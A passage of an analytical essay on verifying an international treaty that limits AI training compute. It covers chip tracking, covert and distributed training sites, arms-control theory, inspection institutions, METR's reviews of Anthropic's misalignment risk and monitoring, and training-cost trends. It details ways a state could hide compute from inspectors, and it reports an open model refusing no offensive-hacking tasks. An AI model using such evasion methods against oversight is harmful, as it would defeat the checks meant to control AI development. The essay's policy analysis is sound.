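Inspectors would record each chip's serial number at the factory, follow the chip through testing, packaging and delivery, and check that it arrived at a declared data centre. A few companies dominate the supply chain. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips reliably and stop production if tracking failed.

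That confidence depends on each government enforcing the rules honestly at home. Koopmanschap and Barten say they did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. China makes some of its own AI chips, so foreign inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's records.

Owners could also claim that chips had broken. A company with a million chips that falsely reported 1 per cent of them as scrap could hide 10,000, enough for a year-long training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors would therefore have to see the broken chips and make sure that nobody repaired them.

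Chips already sold are the weakest point, because nobody tracked them from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, but that roughly a million might remain unaccounted for. Most of that million are presumably doing ordinary work for owners who never had a reason to disclose them, but a secret project of 8,000 chips would need less than 1 per cent of them.

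Outside estimates of chip sales are much too rough to reveal so small a gap. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database relies on financial reports, company statements and news coverage, and the high end of a typical estimate is about twice the low end. Even for Nvidia, where it is most confident, Epoch AI estimates that the company sold between 676,000 and 930,000 H100s and similar H200s in the third quarter of 2024. The difference is 254,000 chips, enough for more than 30 secret projects of 8,000 chips each. Nvidia's own sales records would narrow the range considerably, but they can't show where every resold chip went.

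The problem grows with the stock of chips, even if the inspectors' accuracy stays the same. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the yearly growth of total computing capacity at 2.6-fold. Suppose the world starts with 20 million H100-equivalents and inspectors always miss 1 per cent. At 2.6-fold growth, the number they miss would rise from 200,000 to 520,000 after a year and 1.35 million after two. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips. One per cent of that shipment would supply two and a half projects of 8,000 H100-equivalents each.

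China has fewer chips to divert. Epoch AI's *AI chips* overview estimates that since 2022 about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to China, including the chips it makes itself, and 72 per cent to the United States. Ten per cent of a stock of 20 million is 2 million, so China would have to divert one chip in 250 to assemble 8,000 for a secret project.

Once governments tracked every new chip, the hidden stock could no longer grow and would gradually shrink as chips failed. That is a good reason to start a register long before anyone agrees on a treaty. But better algorithms would help a cheat. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, as in the earlier illustration, a project that needs 8,000 chips today would need fewer than 900 in two years.

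### One project at many small sites

A state that feared detection by satellite could divide its 8,000 chips among 80 containers, each holding 100 chips and drawing 0.15 MW. But chips training one model have to combine their results. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different text, and the groups average their changes to the weights after every step. For a model with 200 billion weights at two bytes each, every site would have to exchange about 0.4 terabytes per step. At one step a second, that would require a connection of more than 3 terabits a second at every site.

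Researchers have found ways for sites to exchange results much less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the sites average their changes. In small tests, the method matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication. In the example, exchanging changes every 500 steps cuts the bandwidth needed to about 6.4 gigabits a second, which a commercial fibre line can carry. Compressing the changes reduces it further.

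Public projects have trained models on widely separated computers over the ordinary internet. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used computers on three continents to train a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion pieces of text, which took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. In March 2026 another group announced Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion pieces of text. By the usual formula, that took nearly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. The largest publicly known run, Grok 4, used about a thousand times as much, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Large companies have also trained single models across several data centres, but with very fast private connections.

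Spreading the work across distant sites makes it less efficient. Prime Intellect's chips were computing about 83 per cent of the time when they were on different continents, and 96 per cent when they were all in the United States. Copies of the model that diverge between exchanges may also learn less from the same amount of text, and nobody has published a test measuring this loss for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Each site must have enough memory for a complete copy of the model and its working data, typically about eight times as much as the weights alone. A hundred H100s have 8 terabytes between them, enough for a model with 200 billion weights but not for one with a trillion.

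Suppose all this raises the compute needed by half. The state then needs 12,000 chips at 120 sites. Satellites would probably miss all the sites, but each one needs technicians, deliveries and a network connection. If each site had an independent 2 per cent chance of exposure during the project, the chance of at least one being exposed would be 91 per cent. At 0.1 per cent per site, it would be 11 per cent. A government that already had secure military bases might keep the risk at each site that low, but a company acting without its government's help probably could not.

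### Projects that need little training

A secret project could also start with an existing model, either open-weight or stolen. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid using more than 10²³ FLOP to train such a model further. Eight H100s could perform that much computation in a year, and 100 could do it in a month. Eight fit in one server and draw about 12 kilowatts, too little for satellite images or electricity records to reveal them. Chip accounting would have to be almost perfect to show that eight were missing.

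How much such a project could achieve is less certain. A little further training can make a model better at a narrow task, but large general improvements have taken much more compute. xAI says that roughly half of Grok 4's training compute went on reinforcement learning. On Epoch AI's estimate, that half would be about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or what 20,000 H100s could do in a year.

A hidden site might not have to do all of the training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that much of reinforcement learning is inference. A developer could therefore run that part at sites where only inference is allowed, and use a small secret site just to update the weights.

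A secret site could also use its chips for AI research without training a large model. Suppose 8,000 H100s run a stolen model with a trillion weights at 10 per cent utilisation, since inference often uses chips less efficiently than training does. Each chip would produce about 50 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, so the site could run 8,000 copies at roughly that speed. If the model could do research alone, the site would amount to a large laboratory drawing 12 MW of power.

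### How large could it be, and for how long?

Suppose a state keeps some H100s from before a treaty and runs them at 40 per cent utilisation. At a single site just below 10 MW, it can run about 6,700 chips and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 14 months. If it can disguise a 150 MW site as a mine or a factory, it can run 100,000 chips and reach 10²⁷ FLOP in less than ten months. A million chips would need about 1,500 MW, more than New Carlisle, so a single secret site of that size is very unlikely to escape notice.

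The project also has to stay secret for long enough to finish. If inspectors and spies have a 5 per cent chance of discovering it each month, it has a 49 per cent chance of staying secret for 14 months and a 16 per cent chance of staying secret for three years. At 2 per cent a month, those chances are 75 and 48 per cent. Nobody knows the true rate for AI. Iraq kept a much bulkier project secret for most of a decade, but its neighbours had no satellites and no right to demand sudden visits. Using more chips would shorten the work but make the site easier to find.

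How much an undiscovered project matters depends on how much computation everyone else is allowed to use. A secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be a hundred times the legal maximum under a ceiling of 10²⁴, and might give its owner a commanding lead, but it would be only a tenth of the maximum under a ceiling of 10²⁷. A strict ceiling therefore gives a state more to gain by cheating, and lets it cheat with fewer chips. Inspectors could probably enforce a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP against most hidden projects now, but to enforce a ceiling of 10²⁴ they would have to find projects with as few as 80 chips.

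## Who would inspect, and why would anyone let them in?

Iraq accepted inspectors because it had just lost a war. The United States and China would have to accept them by choice, which states seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states resist inspection because an inspector who sees enough to confirm that a state is complying may also see how to defeat it. The paper uses this to explain why rivals spend huge sums on arms to reach a balance of power that they could have negotiated without the expense. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state can remove that fear by letting its rival inspect.

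### Enough access, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman model two states, one that could arm and one that could monitor it. In each period, a secret attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Success brings a gain of *G*, compared with what the state would get if its rival caught and punished it. The rival detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability *τ*. It can offer a reward worth up to *S* for compliance, and withdraws the reward if it discovers cheating. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, a deal can hold if

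[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose. It includes *λ* because in the model everyone learns immediately when an attempt succeeds. The right side is the expected profit from cheating.

Suppose, for illustration, that *λ* is 10 per cent, *k* is 2 and *S* is 20. The rival then needs at least a 33 per cent chance of detecting an attempt if the new weapon is worth 100, and at least 61 per cent if it is worth 150. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons therefore needs less monitoring than a total ban, because one hidden bomb matters less. A low ceiling on AI training is hard to enforce for the same reason.

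Access also has an upper limit. Inspectors may include spies, who can recruit agents, pick targets or notice weaknesses. Beyond some level of access, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the deal, and the other state, foreseeing this, refuses. Suppose that level is reached when access gives a 50 per cent chance of detection. A deal is then possible for the weapon worth 100, with a chance of detection between 33 and 50 per cent, but not for the one worth 150.

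In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspection revealed only whether each side was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. The obstacle is therefore the other secrets an inspector might learn, rather than distrust itself.

Coe and Vaynman find the pattern in three periods. Iraq suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein expected the United States to use the access to help overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The powers did limit battleships, which spies could count. In the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside, and the few with inspections came when both sides thought inspection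 posed little risk. The arms races in these periods account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Other obstacles may also have contributed to the failures of arms control.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and Washington asked for seven. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, retells the story in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept and how much spying it would risk, rather than an expert's calculation. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the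 treaty's wording. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive checks.

Opponents of a complete ban on nuclear tests made the good technical argument that a state could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large enough cavern. The effect was real, but nobody knew how practical the method was, so opponents assumed it would be easy and supporters assumed a state that tried it would probably get caught. Daley expects the same dispute over AI. Anyone who dislikes an agreement could cite covert channels or hidden data centres as proof that nobody can verify it, and some of those objections would be sound.

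Better monitoring might not end the argument over access, because the same tools also improve spying. Daley gives the example of a company that reports only how much its chips are working. A rival might infer from a series of these reports how often the company runs experiments or how reliable its data centres are. By combining them with satellite images, hiring and publications, the rival might work out when the company's next model is due. It can also store the reports and analyse them years later with a stronger AI. A cautious government would therefore share less. Its rival would then be less sure that it was complying, and the rival's hawks would demand more access than before.

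Daley infers this loop from theory and nuclear history, and nobody has yet seen it in AI negotiations. It also depends on why arms control meets domestic opposition, which political scientists dispute. Coe and Vaynman think this opposition is strong only because inspection really does expose secrets. If so, the sealed rooms and cryptographic proofs that engineers are developing should win over many hawks. Daley relies on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which politicians decide how much risk is acceptable and sometimes use uncertainty as a weapon. On that view, hawks could respond to each improvement by raising their demands. The 1963 talks are consistent with both accounts.

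He suggests two ways to slow the loop down. First, engineers should show what each device reveals beyond compliance, including what someone could learn by combining many reports, and let the inspected side check what inspectors kept. Second, the two sides should test devices together before their negotiating positions harden. Nuclear scientists did this for the test-ban treaty of 1996, but it took them two decades.

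### Is AI more like a missile or a brewery?

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines how a technology's civilian uses affect arms control. Daley takes up two of its cases. Missiles in silos are large, stay where they are and look like nothing else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of legitimate trade secrets. A large data centre is as easy to see as a silo, but what happens inside is closer to the fermenter case, because the same chips may train a commercial product in the morning and be used by an intelligence agency in the afternoon.

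Coe and Vaynman's theory also implies that openness is riskier for some states than for others. A country with a free press and civilian-owned sites has less to reveal than one whose government controls both. This suggests that China would find inspections more threatening than the United States would, especially if Arnold is right that China already sees more of American AI work than the United States sees of China's. However, AI companies' trade secrets may affect the balance of power, so civilian ownership reduces the risk of inspection less than it would at a uranium plant.

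A state must also want what the agreement offers. Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but neither has to stop. Both gain some warning. He thinks this is attractive only if both expect to go on developing AI, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and avoiding emergency efforts to catch up matters more to them than secrecy. A leading state that expects a lasting monopoly has no reason to join, because the warning would help only its rival.

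Coe and Vaynman's model seems to contradict this because it allows a deal however great the temptation, but in their model the other side pays for restraint. A leader expecting to dominate the world would want a very large payment, and Daley's agreement offers none. The leader might still join if it doubted that it would win or feared sabotage along the way. Timing could help too. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues in her 2026 book on arms control that the uncertainty caused by a change of political leader or by social unrest can make agreements between enemies possible.

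### Who has done the inspecting

For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses this example to introduce an Uppsala University database of 99 verification arrangements in more than 30 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

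Who inspects varies with the number of parties to a treaty. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, used the same data and found that in treaties between two states, the states inspected each other in 58 of 61 arrangements. In treaties with more members, states did the inspecting themselves in 53 per cent of arrangements, a body created by the treaty did it in 26 per cent, and another outside body did it in 21 per cent. One reason to use a separate body is that a hundred states can't easily organise thousands of mutual visits. Another, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, is that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politics.

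Outside bodies also carried out 9 of the 13 "challenge" verifications, which check a suspected violation, although they ran only 21 of the 99 arrangements. These correlations come from a small sample, but they suggest that a deal between Washington and Beijing would begin with each inspecting the other, and that a wider treaty would need an institution.

When rivals inspect each other, each government can rely on its own experts, whom it trusts, but this is also the arrangement in which an inspector is most likely to be a spy. The team at Votkinsk could do much of its job from the gate because missiles have to leave by road, but inspectors at a gate would miss a trained model sent out over a cable.

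An international body would have some independence, but it would need the power to compel disclosure. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that nuclear inspectors use. Anyone with funding could build a public database of news, patents and chip shipments, like the one IAEA analysts update daily. Voluntary reports from companies would be somewhat harder to get. An itemised list of all the hardware in a data centre, the equivalent of a uranium inventory, would require a central authority with the power to demand it, and no such authority exists.

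Even an authority with strong powers may not use them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states tend not to request a challenge inspection when a great power backs the suspect. They therefore propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This is sensible in principle, but current sensors raise far too many false alarms for every alarm to trigger an inspection.

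Recruiting inspectors would also be difficult, because senior engineers on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, while inspectors at the nuclear and chemical-weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000. Paying 100 inspectors $3 million each would cost $300 million a year, much less than the cost of a large data centre, so governments could afford the salaries if they were willing to pay inspectors more than ministers. It would be harder to stop inspectors from joining the companies they had inspected. The chemical-weapons agency already loses experienced staff because they must leave after seven years.

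Inspectors would also have to keep changing their methods. The chemical-weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work, but AI abilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. If preparation took two decades, as it did for the test-ban treaty, AI would go through at least ten such cycles in that time.

A government could instead inspect its own companies. Chennery and colleagues recommend this for the near term, while states prepare an international inspectorate. A government can write its inspection powers into law, and the companies' secrets stay in the country. But it may also want its companies to win, so a rival government would not trust its word alone. Daley's plan combines national and international oversight. National law would require companies to keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run secretariat would check those records and ask for access when something looked wrong.

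### What one auditor saw

Private auditors have had more access to AI companies than any international inspector. In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the study.

METR's scrutiny of Anthropic shows how much an outside review depends on access. In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) on its own models. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company had raised its rating of the danger from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua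 and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut parts of it, but it made no cuts.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of its safeguards and training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Even this limited access was therefore useful, but the reviewers could not check the evidence behind the report or establish that the models were safe.

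*Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that in September Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic with the right to publish their main findings, and that Elon Musk and Sam Altman expressed support within hours. Access improved from 15 October, when six METR staff had office space, company hardware and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

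METR published its first results from much deeper access on 5 November. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarized them as showing that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

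Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where it had relied on the missing evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. This is Coe and Vaynman's problem on a small scale, because evidence that informs an auditor can also help a competitor. A Chinese official would have even less reason than an American reader to trust the auditor.

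Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. It is also small. Its willingness to criticise Anthropic in public is some evidence of independence, but Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, including in response to criticism. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority that METR lacks.

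Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies make few safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that the science of measuring loss of control is very young. Changing auditors would not solve this problem. An auditor can count the chips a company uses for research, but nobody yet knows how to measure how far its models can be trusted.

### Promises and inspections in December 2026

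On 29 September 2026, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be hired before there are standards to check the companies against.

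On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

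The United States and China are talking about AI, but neither has announced that it will admit the other's inspectors. Inspection today consists mostly of evaluators testing models and reading documents at companies that invited them.

Companies can also change their promises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic dropped a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show the risk was acceptable. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

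### Can companies lawfully agree to slow down?

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may delay a product by itself, but if several agree to delay theirs, customers can argue that they have formed a cartel. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers allege that public support for slowing AI development by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, so the case may depend on what the executives said to one another in private.

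Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about such a waiver for *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption would give companies more certainty, but it might also protect agreements to keep prices high or newcomers out.

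The dispute affects who can inspect. If rivals showed one another how they use their chips, they would be exchanging the kind of information that worries antitrust lawyers. An outside auditor who reported only whether each company had kept to a limit would reduce the antitrust risk. A law that imposed the limit would reduce it further, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement among themselves.

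### What happens after someone cheats?

Detection deters only if something follows. Suppose inspectors discover a violation with probability *p*, and other governments then act with probability *e*. If they act, the cheat loses its gain *G* and suffers a further penalty *P*. Cheating does not pay if

*P* > *G*(1 − *pe*)/*pe*

If inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a violation and governments are certain to respond, a penalty worth a quarter of the gain is enough to deter it. If governments respond to only half of detected violations, the penalty must be one and a half times the gain. Deterrence therefore depends as much on governments' willingness to respond as on inspectors' ability to detect violations.

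NIPP (2026), an occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, argues that Washington usually avoids acting on violations to protect the arms-control process, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The institute is a strong critic of arms control, but the temptation to overlook violations is real. A government may also stay silent to protect its spies, since publishing the evidence can show the cheat how to hide better.

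Daley wants the parties to decide in advance what counts as a serious breach and what would follow, starting with mild steps such as extra inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. Such sanctions are believable because they do relatively little harm to the states imposing them, but a state that expected AI to make it dominant might accept them. If that state depended on imported chips, cutting off its supply would hurt it more than these sanctions. But it would still have the chips already in its data centres, which might be enough to finish developing the AI.

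The other side could also suspend the agreement, which is the basic punishment in Coe and Vaynman's model. That threat is credible, but carrying it out also frees the cheating state from the agreement's limits. A state may also suspend inspections before anyone accuses it of cheating. In 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped taking part in the transparency arrangements of New START, its last nuclear treaty with the United States, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

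Force would remain an option, with the same dangers as threats of sabotage. Every response also depends on how quickly inspectors discover a violation. If they find a forbidden training run in progress, the other side can demand that it stop. Once someone has copied the finished model, cutting off chips may limit how widely its owner can use it, but no penalty can guarantee that every copy is deleted.

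## What keeps newcomers out, and for how long?

Threats and inspections both work better when only a few organisations can build dangerous AI. The United States can bargain with China, but it could hardly watch or threaten ten thousand laboratories. How long that number stays small depends on what a newcomer wants to do. Building the best current model costs billions of dollars. Matching last year's best costs much less, and the cost keeps falling. Using a model someone else built may take only a few servers. People who disagree about whether anyone can stop AI from spreading are often thinking of different tasks.

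### Building the best model of the day

The largest publicly known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same run would take about 350 million chip-hours on H100s that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $700 million. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 145,000 chips and 220 megawatts, which is a fifth of the power capacity of Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site.

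The price of entry has risen steeply. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) puts the computing cost of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 at $4.6 million or more, and reports that the compute used for the largest models had doubled about every six months since 2010.

The final training run is only part of the cost. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, buying the 145,000 chips would cost $4.5 billion, and the leading companies own several times that much computing power because they run many experiments before committing to a large run. They also need people who can design those experiments. At salaries of $500,000 to $3 million, a team of 500 senior engineers costs $250 million to $1.5 billion a year.

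A newcomer with money and chips can still fail to train a large model. As a training run grows, the adjustments to the weights can become uselessly large or small, and the chips can run out of memory or spend too long exchanging data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes much of the research on model design as the removal of such obstacles. Even OpenAI seems to have failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. People in the industry commonly accept this, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous forum writer.

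Know-how can also make the final training run cheap. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which would cost under $140 million at the same rent. A newcomer with $140 million could not do the same, because it would not know which of thousands of possible designs and data mixtures to use. Anthropic presumably learned this through years of experiments that cost far more.

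### Matching last year's best

For a newcomer content with an older level of ability, two trends lower the price. Chips do more operations per dollar each year, and better algorithms and data reduce the operations needed. If *h* is the yearly gain from hardware and *a* the yearly gain from algorithms, then

cost after *t* years = starting cost / (*h* × *a*)ᵗ

Pilz and colleagues report that the number of operations a dollar could buy on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which makes *h* about 1.41. For *a*, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. A halving every *m* months means a yearly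 gain of 2^(12/*m*), so *a* is about 2.83.

Together, the two gains would cut the cost of training a given model by a factor of four each year. A model that costs $700 million to train today would cost $175 million after one year, $44 million after two and $11 million after three.

Pilz and colleagues report two real cases in which the price of training fell at about this speed. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the price fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. Two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Both cases involve much smaller systems than today's.

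Patel and Han's experiment suggests a slower rate. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They trained small models with different combinations of the two, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two factors multiply, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 44 over six years, or about 1.9 a year.

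The table applies each rate to the $700 million model and assumes the same hardware gain throughout. The last column shows when a group with $10 million could afford the training run.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly fall in compute | Yearly fall in cost | Cost after three years | Time until $10 million is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 times | 7.5 times | $1.7 million | 2.1 years |
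| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 times | 4.0 times | $11 million | 3.1 years |
| Patel and Han, data and recipes | 1.9 times | 2.7 times | $37 million | 4.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 times | 2.6 times | $42 million | 4.5 years |
| Patel and Han, recipes only | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | $129 million | 7.5 years |

Modest differences between estimates of the yearly rate compound, so after three years the highest cost in the table is 77 times the lowest. But in every row except the last, the $10 million group catches up within five years.

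Which row fits the largest models is hard to know. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, 50 million times less than Grok 4. They warn that selecting data carefully may matter less for a large model, which has room to learn from poor text as well as good. They also think that better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible, which a small experiment can't show. In a public contest, entrants train a copy of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, as fast as possible on eight H100s. METR (2026) similarly warns that what speeds up training at that size may do little for a model with more than 100 billion weights.

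The formula also covers only part of how companies now improve their models. As Kaplan's figures showed, models with similar pretraining loss can differ widely in ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Nobody has a ten-year record of how fast this later stage of training becomes cheaper. The formula leaves out the cost of staff and failed experiments. It also assumes that the newcomer can buy chips at the market price, which governments can prevent.

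### Has progress become faster?

Cotra and Denain calculated for METR that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before. If algorithms have suddenly begun to save compute much faster, even the fastest estimates in the table may be too slow.

The calculation doesn't establish that. A developer can lower its loss by using more compute or by using compute better, and OpenAI's chart shows when each model appeared but not how much compute it took. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that version, nobody can calculate a new value of *a*.

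gw offers a fairly ordinary explanation. In March 2026, about when the faster fall began, OpenAI finished a model that its president described as two years of research bearing fruit at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems with pretraining, applied the ideas it had accumulated, and used computing capacity that it had not been able to exploit before. The faster fall would then show one company catching up, and might soon slow. gw does not claim to be sure, but calls this "the null hypothesis to beat", and it fits the public facts well.

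The measurement may be at fault too. OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of its own code, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the figures may not account for differences in how GPT-4 and GPT-4o split text into pieces. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though the blog's author doubts it. METR itself noted on 5 December that two broader indexes of ability show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

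The finding is a reason to take the faster rates seriously, but it doesn't provide a number for the formula. Even a real breakthrough at OpenAI would lower a newcomer's costs only after the method leaked or someone else rediscovered it.

### Using a model someone else built

A newcomer can skip most of the cost of training by obtaining an existing model's weights or copying its behaviour, or it can learn the methods and train its own model more cheaply.

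The simplest way to get the weights is to download them. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion weights. The file is about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the compressed model fits on three servers of eight H100s each, which would cost about $750,000 in total at the 2025 price. Because only about 104 billion of the weights are active for each token, the three servers could produce about 11,500 tokens a second at 10 per cent utilisation, enough to run 230 copies at 50 tokens a second each.

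That is a lot of money for a lone criminal and very little for a government or a company. People who can't afford the servers can pay Moonshot to run the model, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison (2026) says in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. But Moonshot can then see the requests and refuse some of them.

Someone who runs the weights privately has no such supervisor, and some open models refuse very little to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model, refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses.

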